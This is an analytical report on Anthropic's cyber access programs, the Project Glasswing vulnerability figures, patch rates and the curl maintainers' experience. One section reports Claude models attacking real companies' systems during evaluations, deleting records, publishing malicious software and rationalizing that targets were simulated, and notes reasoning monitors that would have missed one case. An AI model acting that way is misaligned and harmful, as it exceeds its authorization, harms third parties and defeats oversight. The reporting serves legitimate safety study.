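Even with better classifiers, monitoring would still miss some misuse. A tester could have Claude write an exploit for an authorized test and later use it on a different company without Claude's help, and Anthropic's records would show only the permitted work. Monitoring is more useful when Claude carries out the attack itself, because the records then include the systems Claude contacts and what it does there.

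### If an outsider gets access

Outsiders reportedly gained access to Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it, two weeks before Bloomberg broke the story on April 21. According to Arab News' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026), a handful of people in a private online forum had used the model regularly since the announcement. Fortune (2026) reported that one of them was an Anthropic contractor or worked for one, that the group also drew on information from an earlier leak, and that it still had access when Bloomberg published.

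The evidence that the group gained access is fairly strong, because Bloomberg saw screenshots and a live demonstration (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating a report of unauthorized access through an outside vendor's systems. The claim that the group did not use the model for cyberattacks is less certain, because it comes from a person familiar with the matter.

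The reported weak point in this episode was one of Anthropic's own suppliers, which is awkward for a program based on selecting users carefully. The CVP now requires phishing-resistant logins and short-lived keys, which would make it harder to steal a member's access. But these requirements apply to members, so they might not have prevented this episode.

Monitoring might not have caught the group quickly either. If its members really used the model for harmless tasks, a misuse detector would have had little to find. Account activity that didn't match the owner's usual behavior would have been a better clue. EFS looks for signs of stolen or leaked credentials, and one reason Anthropic wants stored data is to recognize such abnormal activity.

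Anthropic had also begun tightening its own security in early April. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a company-wide effort that moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. The effort also reduced the number of accounts with standing access to model weights or customer data, among other changes. These steps protect against more serious breaches than the one in April, which Anthropic could end by cutting off the group's access.

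### If Claude attacks the wrong target

Claude may attack a system outside the test even when the tester has permission, good intentions and a secure login. Anthropic has found four cases in which its models gained unauthorized access to real organizations' systems during evaluations.

OpenAI reported on July 21 that its models had escaped an isolated test environment and accessed the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs and disclosed three incidents on July 30. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported that the earliest dated from April. In August, while collecting records for an outside investigation, Anthropic found transcripts that its review had missed, including one of an incident from January.

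Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including many unrelated to cybersecurity. An automated scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. Anthropic published the results in September, and The Next Web covered them in *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*.

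| Model | What it did | How it treated signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Opus 4.6 | Broke into third parties' systems after it was unable to abort its task | Anthropic had not yet studied this in depth |
| Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company in four runs, downloaded user data and deleted records | Recognized that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise |
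| Mythos 5 | Published malicious software that 15 real systems installed, then entered a security company's database | Kept stating that it was in a simulation, despite strong evidence against that |
| Internal research model | Broke into one company's application after scanning about 9,000 targets | Eventually concluded that the target was real and stopped |

All four incidents happened in evaluations built by Irregular, the firm behind CyScenarioBench. Each evaluation was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model had to find a piece of secret information on another machine. The instructions didn't specify which systems the model was allowed to attack. They stated that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. The models ran without the usual cyber safeguards because Anthropic wanted to measure what the models could do.

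When Anthropic contacted the affected organizations in July, the two it could reach had not noticed anything, so victims could not be relied on to raise the alarm.

### How Anthropic changed its explanation

In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, meaning that the test setup was more at fault than the models' conduct. The models had received false information, and Anthropic thought they had "arguably reasonably" believed that real systems were part of the simulation.

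By September, Anthropic had become more critical of the models' behavior and identified two faults in it. One was biased reasoning, in which a model interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing. The other was recklessness, a willingness to cause harm to complete a task. Anthropic conceded that it had relied too much on what the models wrote about their own beliefs.

The change is based partly on experiments in which Anthropic restarted the models from points in the original runs and altered the evidence they saw. When Anthropic made it clearer that the internet was real, Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm more often but did not meaningfully change its behavior. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 responded better, going ahead with the attack much less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorized it.

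In the original incident, the internal research model stopped on its own, which Anthropic found encouraging in July. But it continued the attack in most of the repeated runs, so stopping the first time may have been luck.

Anthropic still described the misconduct as narrow. It said the models were trying to finish the exercise, and it found no sign that they coordinated with other agents, pursued goals of their own or tried to hide what they had done. METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, is investigating with access to Anthropic's transcripts and staff. This check is useful because Anthropic has already had to correct both the number of incidents and its explanation of them.

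In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. The newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 still did so roughly 30% of the time, but only after correctly stating that their environment was simulated. The test therefore doesn't show how often they would attack a system they had identified as real.

### How far this applies to approved customers

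Anthropic believes such behavior is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told Claude to carry out a cyberattack. That is reasonable for most customers and for much of the work under Defense Access, but less reassuring for Red Team Access, where the purpose is to attack systems.

Anthropic found that Fable 5's cyber classifiers would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth. But the classifiers for Red Team Access might not have blocked them, because Red Team Access exists to allow that kind of work.

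Other differences make customers' work less risky than the evaluations. A professional tester normally agrees in advance on a list of permitted targets and can stop the model if it goes beyond them. The evaluations ran for roughly 10 to 34 hours, with false instructions about the internet and no stated limits on targets. Anthropic also runs such evaluations many thousands of times, so even rare misconduct is more likely to appear.

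The incidents don't give customers a usable error rate. The July review found six harmful runs among 141,006, or about one in 23,500, but that total doesn't show in how many runs the model reached the internet and had a reason to attack something there. A red team's model often has both internet access and a reason to attack. On August 4, the UK AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions on the live internet during a test for which the institute had deliberately given it access. Telling a model correctly that it is connected is evidently not enough to keep it within its limits.

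The evaluations most closely resemble the work of customers who supervise Claude only loosely. A tester who approves each important step can notice an unfamiliar company name, but one who starts an agent in the evening and reads the report the next morning depends on automated controls.

Monitoring after the fact is a weak substitute in that situation. When Anthropic tested new offline monitors that read a model's written reasoning, they caught the other incidents but would have missed the Mythos 5 one, because the reasoning led them to judge that nothing was real. Anthropic's new live monitors, which can block an action before the model takes it, caught these behaviors reliably. However, Anthropic built these monitors for its own tests and training, and does not list them among the CVP's safeguards.

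Limits on data retention would also make it harder for Anthropic to repeat its search for old incidents among customers. The January incident went unnoticed until August, but Anthropic still had the transcript. It normally deletes customers' data after 30 days unless its systems have flagged something, and under the exemption it has no data to search.

In August, Anthropic asked organizations that test its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to follow stricter practices:

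- block internet access by default and check the isolation before every evaluation
- tell the model which targets and actions are allowed, in the form of instructions
- confirm that the task can be solved within those limits
- monitor the model continuously and end the run if it goes outside them

Anthropic said at the time that it was developing similar practices for partners using Mythos 5. A red team can easily adopt some of these, such as giving Claude an explicit list of targets. Complete isolation is impossible if the target is a live system, so the team depends on its outbound network controls, which work only if it configures them correctly. In Irregular's evaluations, neither Anthropic nor Irregular had noticed that the connection was open.

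## What does the figure of 129,000 verified vulnerabilities count?

The figure comes from a survey in which some of Project Glasswing's partners told Anthropic how many vulnerabilities they had found. Their answers added up to at least 129,000 verified flaws for April to July 2026. Many of these flaws are probably in private code or online services and will never get a public record. Anthropic has released only totals for the partners, so outsiders can judge whether the number is plausible but can't confirm it.

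### The numbers Anthropic gave

Anthropic announced the partner figure on October 6. It also reported that its own scans of open-source software had found 5,500 more verified vulnerabilities between April and October, and that more than 33,000 of all these flaws had "so far" been rated critical or high severity. Anthropic called this a likely undercount because the survey data came from only a subset of partners, and it expected the true impact to be "at least five times higher," as quoted by The Hacker News.

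An older figure, from May, often appears next to these.

| Figure | Severity | Who found the flaws | Period | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10,000 | High or critical | About 50 partners | Up to May 22 | Not stated |
| At least 129,000 | Any | A subset of partners | April to July | Survey |
| 5,500 | Any | Anthropic, in open-source software | April to October | Human review of Claude's findings |
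| More than 33,000 | High or critical | Apparently both of the groups above | April to October | Ratings of the 129,000 and the 5,500 |

The Reuters report in Claims Journal opens with "more than 100,000" vulnerabilities, which rounds down the figure of 129,000 it gives in the next paragraph.

### Who verified the flaws?

Anthropic has explained what "verified" means only for the open-source findings, which make up about 4% of the total. In May, it said that one of six independent security firms, or occasionally Anthropic's own staff, reproduced each flaw Claude had reported and reassessed its severity.

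This work is slow, and by October 8 people had reviewed only about 6,000 of the more than 29,000 candidate findings from the scans, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). The 5,500 are almost certainly the reviewed findings that turned out to be real. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026) reports that Anthropic's public dashboard listed 4,576 confirmed findings on August 26 and 6,009 on November 2. If reviewers worked at a steady pace between those dates, they would have confirmed about 5,440 by October 6.

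Anthropic's definition of a valid finding includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers decline to fix, as Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing*, an analysis for the German site KIberblick. VulnCheck considers it odd that Anthropic's share of valid findings rose to 94.2% while duplicates and withdrawn reports piled up. The definition makes sense for measuring the model's accuracy, because Claude was right about a flaw even if somebody else reported it first. But the 5,500 is somewhat too high as a count of the new flaws the scans have uncovered.

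The result also depends on who confirms the findings. Cornelißen cites an account by Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer of the data-transfer tool curl, of the check of five "confirmed" findings from Mythos in May. After hours of work, one low-severity vulnerability remained.

For the other 96%, the partners presumably verified their own findings. They know their code, can test it freely, and have little reason to invent flaws in their own products. But Anthropic does not appear to have published a common standard for verification, so one company may count a flaw only after its engineers have exploited it on a test machine, while another may count anything an engineer thought worth repairing.

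The best evidence of a partner's own checking comes from Cloudflare, which had found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems by May. Its team judged the model's false positive rate to be better than that of human testers, though Anthropic didn't give the rate. To make that judgment, Cloudflare's engineers must have checked at least a good part of what the model reported.

### How serious are they?

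About a quarter of the verified flaws, or 33,000, are rated high or critical. The share is 24.5% if those 33,000 come from both groups of findings, as Anthropic's wording suggests, and 25.6% if they all come from the partners.

The words "so far" imply that some flaws had no rating yet. If a third were still unrated, the 33,000 would be about 37% of the rated ones. The share is therefore at least a quarter, if the ratings are right.

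The share of high or critical bugs is similar in other Glasswing numbers. Of Cloudflare's 2,000 bugs, 400 (20%) were high or critical. In May, Mythos Preview itself rated 6,202 of its 23,019 open-source findings (27%) as high or critical.

Publicly catalogued flaws tend to be more serious. In Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities*, a dataset built on the CVE catalogue, 51% of the entries published from April to July were rated high (7.0 or more) or critical (9.0 or more) on a standard scale from 0 to 10. The difference may arise because companies that scan their own code also count minor flaws for which they would never file a public entry.

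It is unclear who rated the partners' flaws. If Claude did, the ratings may be too high. In the May review of open-source findings, 1,587 flaws that Mythos Preview had rated high or critical proved real, but the reviewers agreed with the rating for only 1,094 (69%). The same correction would reduce 33,000 to about 22,700. Cornelißen cites a later comparison in which Claude rated 91.5% of findings high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%. If the partners' own engineers set the ratings, no correction is needed.

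### Where does the factor of five come from?

Anthropic didn't specify which number it was multiplying by five when it wrote of the "true impact." Multiplying 129,000 gives 645,000 vulnerabilities, and multiplying 33,000 gives 165,000 serious ones. The factor shouldn't apply to the 5,500 open-source flaws, because Anthropic counted those itself.

The simplest explanation is that about a fifth of the partners answered the survey, and that Anthropic assumed the others had found as many flaws each. Glasswing had about 200 members from June, so 40 of them would have reported an average of 3,225 flaws each. Anthropic does not appear to have published how many partners responded, or whether it surveyed only some of them or asked everyone and got few answers.

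The assumption that the others found just as many is doubtful, mainly because three quarters of the members joined late. The roughly 50 original participants had almost four months before the end of July, while the 150 that Anthropic added on June 2 had two. Suppose all 40 respondents belonged to the original group, and every other member found flaws at the same monthly rate:

- the 40 respondents found 129,000
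- the 10 other original members found about 32,000
- the 150 newer members, with half the time, found about 242,000

The total is about 403,000, which is three times the survey figure rather than five. With only 20 respondents, the same method gives a factor of more than six. Without the number of respondents, readers can't tell whether "at least five" is cautious or generous.

Company size also matters, because a company like Microsoft or Google has far more code to search than a regional water utility. If the largest companies are missing from the survey, the true total could be much higher than Anthropic expects. If they are included, the remaining members are unlikely to match the respondents' average. Willingness to answer could bias the result in either direction, since a company with impressive results may be keen to report them, while one with an embarrassing number of flaws may keep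 quiet.

Simple multiplication also ignores overlap. If two banks find the same flaw in an open-source library they both use, a survey that adds up their answers counts it twice. This will happen more often as Anthropic includes more partners. It isn't clear whether Anthropic removed such duplicates from the 129,000, or whether any of the 5,500 flaws are also included in the partners' count.

Anthropic may have included other things in "impact," such as findings that partners had not yet verified or flaws they found after July. It may also know a good deal about the partners that did not take part, such as how much they used the models. Only Anthropic can see such data, and it has not shown how it estimated the factor.

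### Did the count grow thirteenfold after May?

On May 22, Anthropic reported that its partners had found more than 10,000 high and critical vulnerabilities. The comparable figure about ten weeks later is 33,000, because the total of 129,000 also includes less severe flaws.

Even then, the two counts differ. Up to 5,500 of the 33,000 could be Anthropic's own open-source findings, so the partners' share is between 27,500 and 33,000. The May total appears to cover all of the roughly 50 partners at the time, while the October total covers an unknown part of a group four times as large. Anthropic also did not call the May findings verified, and its May post credits them to Anthropic and its partners in one place and to the partners alone in another.

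With those reservations, the partners' pace looks fairly steady. They found the first 10,000 serious flaws in about six and a half weeks after the launch. At that rate, the original group alone would have found about 25,600 by the end of July, not far below the range reported in October. The initial pace may have been somewhat slower, because many partners had used Mythos Preview for several weeks before the launch and the May total may include flaws they found then.

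The numbers therefore don't show that discovery sped up over the summer. They don't show that it slowed down either, since most partners' findings may be missing from the later count. They do suggest that the partners were still finding serious flaws after the first few weeks.

### Why aren't most of them in the CVE catalogue?

VulnCheck counted 93,450 CVEs published worldwide in 2026 by November 9. Glasswing's partners reported 38% more flaws than that in the four months from April to July. Epoch AI's data show 30,044 CVEs published over the same period, less than a quarter of the partners' total.

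This does not mean that the partners exaggerated, because many flaws never need a CVE.

Anthropic, one of Glasswing's launch partners, has fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026). Few of these are likely to need a CVE, since customers don't run those systems. "Issues" may be a broader term than "vulnerabilities", and it is unclear whether the 129,000 includes any of them.

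When a company like Cloudflare fixes a vulnerability in a service that runs on its own servers, its customers have nothing to install, and the company often files no CVE.

A vendor can fix a flaw in a routine update without announcing it. Cornelißen notes that Anthropic's public figures don't include flaws that partners such as Microsoft or Cisco find in their own software and quietly patch.

**Unreleased software.** A flaw that developers catch before a product ships never affects a customer. Anthropic expects Mythos-class models to make this more common.

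**Duplicates.** The catalogue needs only one entry for a flaw that several partners found in the same library.

Timing also explains part of the gap. Epoch AI dates each CVE by when it was published, and developers usually publish a flaw only after they have had time to fix it. Flaws that partners found in July may have entered the catalogue in October or later, and some may not be in it yet.

The catalogue gained 17,223 entries in November 2026, up from 5,649 in April and 3,009 in November 2025. Glasswing probably contributed to this increase, but nobody can tell how much, because other AI models also find flaws and OpenAI began a similar program in May. From April to November 2026, developers and researchers published about 61,000 more CVEs than in the same months of 2025. Even if Glasswing's partners had found all of these, more than half of the 129,000 would still have no entry.

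The CVE count also has problems, so the comparison can only be rough. Epoch AI warns that reporting practices vary widely. For instance, the Linux project began issuing its own CVEs in 2024 and has since assigned them to thousands of bug fixes that it copied into older versions of its software.

VulnCheck could attribute only 442 of this year's CVEs to Anthropic, or about 0.5%. It looked for Anthropic's name in CVE records, security advisories, Linux code changes and the company's disclosure ledger. This method is reasonable for tracking Anthropic's own research, but it misses much of the partners' work, because a company that uses Claude to find a flaw in its own product can publish it without mentioning Anthropic. The 442 are therefore a minimum for Glasswing and weak evidence about the 129,000.

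### What can an outsider check?

Outsiders can check the open-source findings best. Anthropic's dashboard shows how many candidate vulnerabilities the company has found, how many were reviewed by humans, and how many proved valid. Once a flaw is public, anyone can read the advisory and the repaired code. This information allowed VulnCheck to criticize the valid-finding rate, and Cornelißen to then compare that criticism with Anthropic's own data.

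There are only a few named examples of the partners' findings. Cloudflare's 2,000 bugs and the 271 vulnerabilities that Mozilla fixed in Firefox 150 would together be less than 2% of the total, even if the survey included both. But they make the total believable. Cloudflare reached 2,000 about a month into the project, and 65 organizations with the same result would have found 130,000 flaws.

Outsiders can't check the severity ratings, the number of duplicates, or the standard each partner used. There is also no public breakdown by type of software or by partner, so they can't tell whether the 129,000 flaws are spread across many organizations or whether a handful of very large companies account for most of them. Repairs are also hard to track because fewer than half of the surveyed partners disclosed how many flaws they had patched, according to Todd in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting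 AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*.

In May, Anthropic held back details of its partners' findings to protect people who had not yet updated their software. Anthropic follows the industry custom of disclosing a flaw 90 days after its discovery, or about 45 days after a patch if that comes sooner. For a flaw that a partner found on July 31, the 90 days ended on October 29. Partners may still want to keep details of their private systems confidential, and some flaws may take longer to repair. But Anthropic could have published in October how many organizations answered, which questions they answered and how it handled duplicates, since none of this would help an attacker.

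## How many of the flaws have been fixed, and are attackers using them?

By November 2, 2026, open-source maintainers had patched 629 of the 5,087 flaws that Anthropic had reported to them, or about one in eight, according to its disclosure dashboard (Anthropic, 2026). Project Glasswing's partners have probably repaired many more in their own products, but most of those repairs leave no public record. VulnCheck knows of only two flaws credited to Anthropic that attackers have exploited, about as many as one would expect from the same number of ordinary flaws.

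### From candidate to installed update

One of the flaws was in wolfSSL, a cryptography library that billions of devices use. The flaw let an attacker forge the certificates that prove a website's identity, so a fake bank site would have looked legitimate. Like every finding, it began as an unconfirmed candidate, which one of the six outside security firms normally checks. If a candidate is real, the maintainers get a private report and time to publish a patch before Anthropic reveals the details.

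wolfSSL's maintainers have published a patch, but it protects only people who install it. The library sits inside other companies' products, so a manufacturer has to put the new version into an update, and the owner of the device has to install that update. Anthropic warns that its count of patches doesn't show how widely people have installed them.

| Stage | Findings on November 2 |
|---|---|
| Candidates | 37,966 |
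| Reviewed by outside firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 (94.2% of those reviewed) |
| Reported to maintainers after review | 1,862 |
| Reported to maintainers without review | 3,225 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched by maintainers | 629 |
| Patch installed by users | Unknown |

Most candidates have not yet been reviewed. Between August 26 and November 2, Claude produced about 11,800 new candidates and the firms reviewed about 1,370, a ratio of nearly nine to one. At that pace, the firms would need about four years to review the candidates that nobody has reviewed or reported, even if Claude stopped scanning today. The queue contains fewer real flaws than candidates because some candidates are wrong and several can stem from the same bug.

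Many confirmed findings are also still waiting to be reported, and maintainers can't be blamed for not fixing flaws they haven't heard about. The firms have confirmed 6,009 findings, but Anthropic lists only 1,862 as reported by that route. It acknowledges that many remain unreported because it and the firms lack the capacity. Others may not need a report because somebody else has already sent one. Some of the delay is deliberate, because Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* commits the company to pacing its reports to what maintainers can handle.

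### What share is fixed?

The share of flaws that have been fixed depends on what counts as fixed and which total is used. The dashboard listed 629 patches on November 2. On the same date, Anthropic's disclosure ledger, which has an entry for each finding the company has reported or plans to report, had 7,349 entries, 217 of them marked "fixed."

| Divided by | 217 ledger entries marked fixed | 629 patches on the dashboard |
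|---|---|---|
| 37,966 candidates | 0.6% | 1.7% |
| 6,009 confirmed flaws | 3.6% | 10.5% |
| 5,087 flaws reported to maintainers | 4.3% | 12.4% |

The percentages in the first row cover Anthropic's whole process, including all the candidates nobody has checked. The last row is the fairest measure of what happens once a maintainer has a report. The middle row is the least meaningful because some of the patches fix flaws that went to maintainers without review and so were never among the 6,009.

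The higher count of fixes is probably more accurate. Anthropic defines it as the number of reported flaws for which maintainers have released a fix, whether or not they replied to the report. The lower count may partly reflect a delay, since the ledger names a flaw's project only after the disclosure period ends, and Anthropic may not mark an entry fixed until then. But a delay can't explain the whole gap. The dashboard already showed 421 patches in late August, and by November the usual 45 days after a patch had passed for all of them. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, noticed the same mismatch in September, when the ledger showed 202 fixes, and suspected that nobody was reviewing the ledger properly.

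As of May, maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 high and critical flaws that Anthropic had reported. Anthropic gave three reasons for the low count. Most reports were still within the customary 90 days, some maintainers publish patches without an advisory, and many were overloaded.

The first reason is now much weaker. On May 22 the dashboard listed 1,596 reported flaws of all severities and 97 patches (Coopersmith, 2026, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*). By August 26 the 90 days had run out for all 1,596. Even if all 421 patches recorded by then had fixed flaws from the May group, about three quarters of that group would still have been unpatched. Accounting for duplicate reports in the May group, and for patches that Anthropic missed, would lower that share somewhat, but it would probably still be high.

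Anthropic also reported in May that serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average. That average presumably covers only flaws that maintainers had already patched, so it is a poor guide to how long the others will take.

### VulnCheck's criticism and its critics

Patrick Garrity, a vulnerability researcher at VulnCheck, has tracked Anthropic's results since April and considers them "damning." In a November 9 post, he argues that Anthropic added nearly 12,000 findings in two months while recording only 15 more fixes, that duplicates and withdrawn reports are piling up, and that volunteers are left to do the checking.

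The figure of 15 is correct for the ledger, where the number of fixes rose from 202 to 217. On the dashboard, the number of patches rose by 208 over the same period, or about 21 a week, compared with about 24 a week between May and August. Repairs therefore continued at a slightly slower pace, although the number of reported flaws had more than tripled since May.

Garrity's reading of the ledger's 1,654 duplicates is also doubtful. Garrity treats them as proof that VulnCheck was right to warn that other people would find and fix the same flaws first if Anthropic withheld its findings. But Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a finding that turned out to be the same bug as another Anthropic finding. If others already knew about the issue, Anthropic withdraws the entry or records that on the finding's page. The rise from two duplicates in September is not a real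 trend, because EconoTimes found that the earlier ledger labeled those two entries "merged."

Other people sometimes fix a flaw before Anthropic reports it. In September, Garrity found 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. In an earlier analysis, VulnCheck described a flaw in OpenSSL, another cryptography library, for which the security firm AISLE had supplied a fix well before Anthropic's report. These cases are better evidence for Garrity's warning than the 1,654 duplicates, though there are far fewer of them.

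Anthropic also appears to have told maintainers about some bugs more than once. In October it said it had sent nearly 5,000 unreviewed reports. In November it listed 3,225, after it stopped counting duplicates and some withdrawn findings. If most of the duplicates were among the unreviewed reports, about a third of those reports described a bug that another report had already covered. Each duplicate would have taken a maintainer time to recognize.

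The various counts of disclosed flaws are easier to reconcile:

- 7,349 is the number of ledger entries. VulnCheck describes them all as "made public," but many show little more than a cryptographic hash and a date.
- 5,087 is the number of flaws that Anthropic has reported to maintainers.
- 4,866 is VulnCheck's count of reported flaws that the ledger doesn't mark as fixed. Adding the 217 fixes gives 5,083, four short of Anthropic's total. Garrity believes a bug in the ledger inflates the number it displays as disclosed.

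VulnCheck gives the number of duplicates as 1,654 in one place and 1,670 in another. Only 1,654 makes the statuses add up to 7,349.

The press article *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) gets some figures wrong. It reports that 4,866 flaws are almost 13% of 5,276, but they are 92% of that total and 13% of all candidates, so the article probably combined a correct percentage with the wrong total. It also puts the 217 fixes at less than 0.5% of everything found, when they are just under 0.6%. More seriously, it describes the 5,276 as validated flaws. They are the ledger entries that remain after removing duplicates and withdrawn findings, and they include thousands of reports that no outside firm had checked.

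In a reply to VulnCheck for KIberblick, Cornelißen objects to using 217 instead of 629. Cornelißen's more important objection is that the ledger covers only Anthropic's own reports to open-source projects, so its fix rate is not Project Glasswing's.

Both writers have a commercial interest in the subject. VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, and Cornelißen notes that Garrity's post ends by promoting the company's products. Cornelißen runs KIberschutz, a small service that also uses AI to find flaws in open-source projects. It has reported 120 flaws in 15 projects, and maintainers have fixed 80% of them. Cornelißen attributes this fix rate to checking every finding and attaching proof before a maintainer sees it.

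That is far better than Anthropic's 12%, and the number of reports per project doesn't explain the difference, since KIberschutz sent an average of eight per project and Anthropic about seven and a half. Careful checking may well be the reason, but KIberschutz could also have chosen more responsive projects or flaws that were easier to fix. The averages also leave out reports from other services, which may be sending dozens to the same project.

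The two sides hardly disagree on the main point. Cornelißen accepts that the burden falls on maintainers, and Anthropic has said since May that checking and fixing flaws is now harder than finding them.

### What happened at curl

The best-documented case is curl, the data-transfer tool that Daniel Stenberg leads. On November 5, Anthropic's OSS Scanner sent curl's maintainers an automated email listing 45 vulnerabilities and 23 ordinary bugs. VulnCheck and Poireault reported early results for 34 of the 45 vulnerability reports. The curl team had decided that 19 were not vulnerabilities and confirmed six as low severity, and it had not yet assessed the other nine.

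The final verdict came on November 18 from Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*:

| Verdict on the 45 reports | Number |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability, low severity | 5 |
| Real bug, but not a vulnerability | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

The last report recommended replacing correct code with a version that would have introduced the vulnerability the report warned about.

In these results, Claude was right that the code had a bug in 41 of the 45 cases (91%), close to the 94.2% on Anthropic's dashboard, but only five of the 45 (11%) were vulnerabilities. Much of the dispute over Anthropic's rate may come from this difference, because a security firm and a maintainer can agree that a bug exists but disagree about whether an attacker could use it.

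Curl classed some of the 36 as ordinary bugs because it has recently been raising its requirements for low-severity vulnerabilities and now dismisses more far-fetched cases. Still, 80% is well above the usual rate of about 43% for vulnerability reports to curl earlier in the year. Stenberg concluded that the reports were of high quality but "way too eager" to call bugs vulnerabilities.

Claude did not exaggerate the severity much. It rated 44 of the 45 reports as low and one as medium, so curl's maintainers did not have to respond to a false emergency. The work came from the number of reports. The maintainers filed each one as a separate public issue, spread over several days to ease the load, and then had to read and assess it. A few of Claude's suggested patches were almost exactly right, but more often the maintainers had to work out the fix themselves from a report that Stenberg found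 far too long. Eleven of the bugs were still open two weeks later.

Curl had dealt with 30 of the 41 real problems, nearly three quarters, in 13 days. That is much faster than the average in Anthropic's ledger and shows how quickly an active, experienced team can work. It is less clear whether the work was worth the effort. Stenberg says that AI tends to find problems no user has ever run into, and that curl may reconsider its participation if the findings remain this trivial.

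### Who does the checking now

Anthropic created OSS Scanner because its reviewers couldn't keep up. The service sends Claude's reports to enrolled projects as soon as they are written, with no human review first. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* describes the service as an optional fast track for established projects whose security matters to many people. The company intends it for projects that can already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws, and acknowledges that many others are overwhelmed.

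By that standard, curl was a borderline candidate. In October, shortly before a fellow maintainer enrolled the project, Stenberg (2026) wrote in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* that curl's key maintainers all felt overloaded. But staying out would not have saved them much work, because many other people have capable models and would probably have reported the same problems.

The fast track removes the wait for the firms' review but lengthens the maintainers' queue. If 94% of findings are real, only about one in 17 unreviewed reports will be false, which is a small drawback compared with hearing about a flaw months earlier. But the firms also rate severity, look for existing fixes and write the report, and maintainers must now do this work as well as repair the flaw. The 94% figure also may not apply to unreviewed findings, since Anthropic has the firms look at the most serious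 candidates first.

Maintainers can't ignore AI-assisted vulnerability reports without leaving users exposed to real flaws. In *ignore the slop* (Stenberg, 2026), curl's lead developer explains that made-up AI reports have practically disappeared since the spring. The project has received hundreds of reports within a few months, all made with some AI involvement, and they are typically accurate. Curl can't refuse to deal with minor vulnerabilities either, because the CVE system has an appeals process and somebody else would then issue the entry.

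Since October 26, curl has instead handled low and medium flaws in public, where anyone can help assess and fix them. Over 90% of reports in recent years fell below high severity. Stenberg admits that this gives attackers slightly longer to exploit these flaws, but he accepts it because the flaws are not terrible and the team sees no alternative.

Anthropic has offered money and computing to ease the shortage. Besides its earlier donations and the $35 million Defender Advantage Fund, it supports the Alpha-Omega project, which helps maintainers sort through bug reports. Anthropic says it also backs Akrites and Gold Eagle, two joint efforts to fix vulnerabilities. The fund's Claude credits can pay for draft patches, but curl's experience suggests that the shortage is of people who know the code well enough to judge them.

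### Repairs that the ledger leaves out

Companies that scan their own code are much better at fixing flaws. Mozilla fixed all 271 vulnerabilities it counted for Firefox 150 in a single release, more than the 217 fixes that Anthropic's ledger shows for hundreds of open-source projects. Mozilla has paid staff who know the code, doesn't have to wait for an outsider's report, and can send updates straight to users. Firefox is also open source, so the difference has more to do with staff and organization than with the license.

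Other businesses show the same pattern. Customers of Anthropic's scanning product, Claude Security, used the publicly available Opus 4.7 to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities in the first three weeks after its launch. Anthropic said they were fast because they were fixing their own code. Anthropic is reporting on its own product, but the figure is plausible because a customer that scans its code has already decided to spend time on repairs.

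Large vendors have also been releasing more fixes. In May, Anthropic reported that the latest release from Palo Alto Networks had over five times as many patches as usual, and that Microsoft expected its releases to keep growing for some time. Microsoft's June release fixed 204 vulnerabilities, 38 of them critical (Ullrich, 2026, *Microsoft June 2026 Patch Tuesday*). Both companies were Glasswing launch partners, but neither figure shows how many of the flaws Claude found.

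Public CVE records suggest the increase is widespread. Epoch AI counted high and critical CVEs published by 21 notable organizations, including Microsoft, Google, Apple, Mozilla and Linux, and found around 1,550 in June and around 2,500 in July. The highest monthly count before the Mythos Preview announcement was about 490.

When Epoch AI first published this comparison, it put the June figure at more than 3.5 times the old record. It now says more than three times, because ratings change after publication and the old record has since risen from about 440 to about 490.

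For a large vendor, a CVE usually comes with a patch, so these numbers are indirect evidence of thousands of repairs. They are weaker evidence that Glasswing caused the increase. It could have contributed, since the increase began in the right month and seven of the 21 organizations were launch partners. But OpenAI's models were also finding flaws by then, and Epoch AI notes that publicity may have led more people to look for them. APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) reports that total CVEs were running more than 46% above forecast in the middle of the year, which analysts attributed partly to AI and partly to changes in how organizations report flaws.

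Changed reporting habits could explain part of this rise, but probably not a fivefold jump within a few months among organizations that had published CVEs for years. The more likely main cause is more intensive searching with AI. The figures don't separate Claude's share from its competitors'.

A wave of patches also makes work for everyone who has to install them. A hospital or a small company must test and apply each update, and until it does, attackers can use the published patch to find the flaw. Stenberg has seen researchers run curl's fixes through AI models as soon as they are announced, looking for similar mistakes nearby, and attackers can do the same.

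### Are attackers using the flaws?

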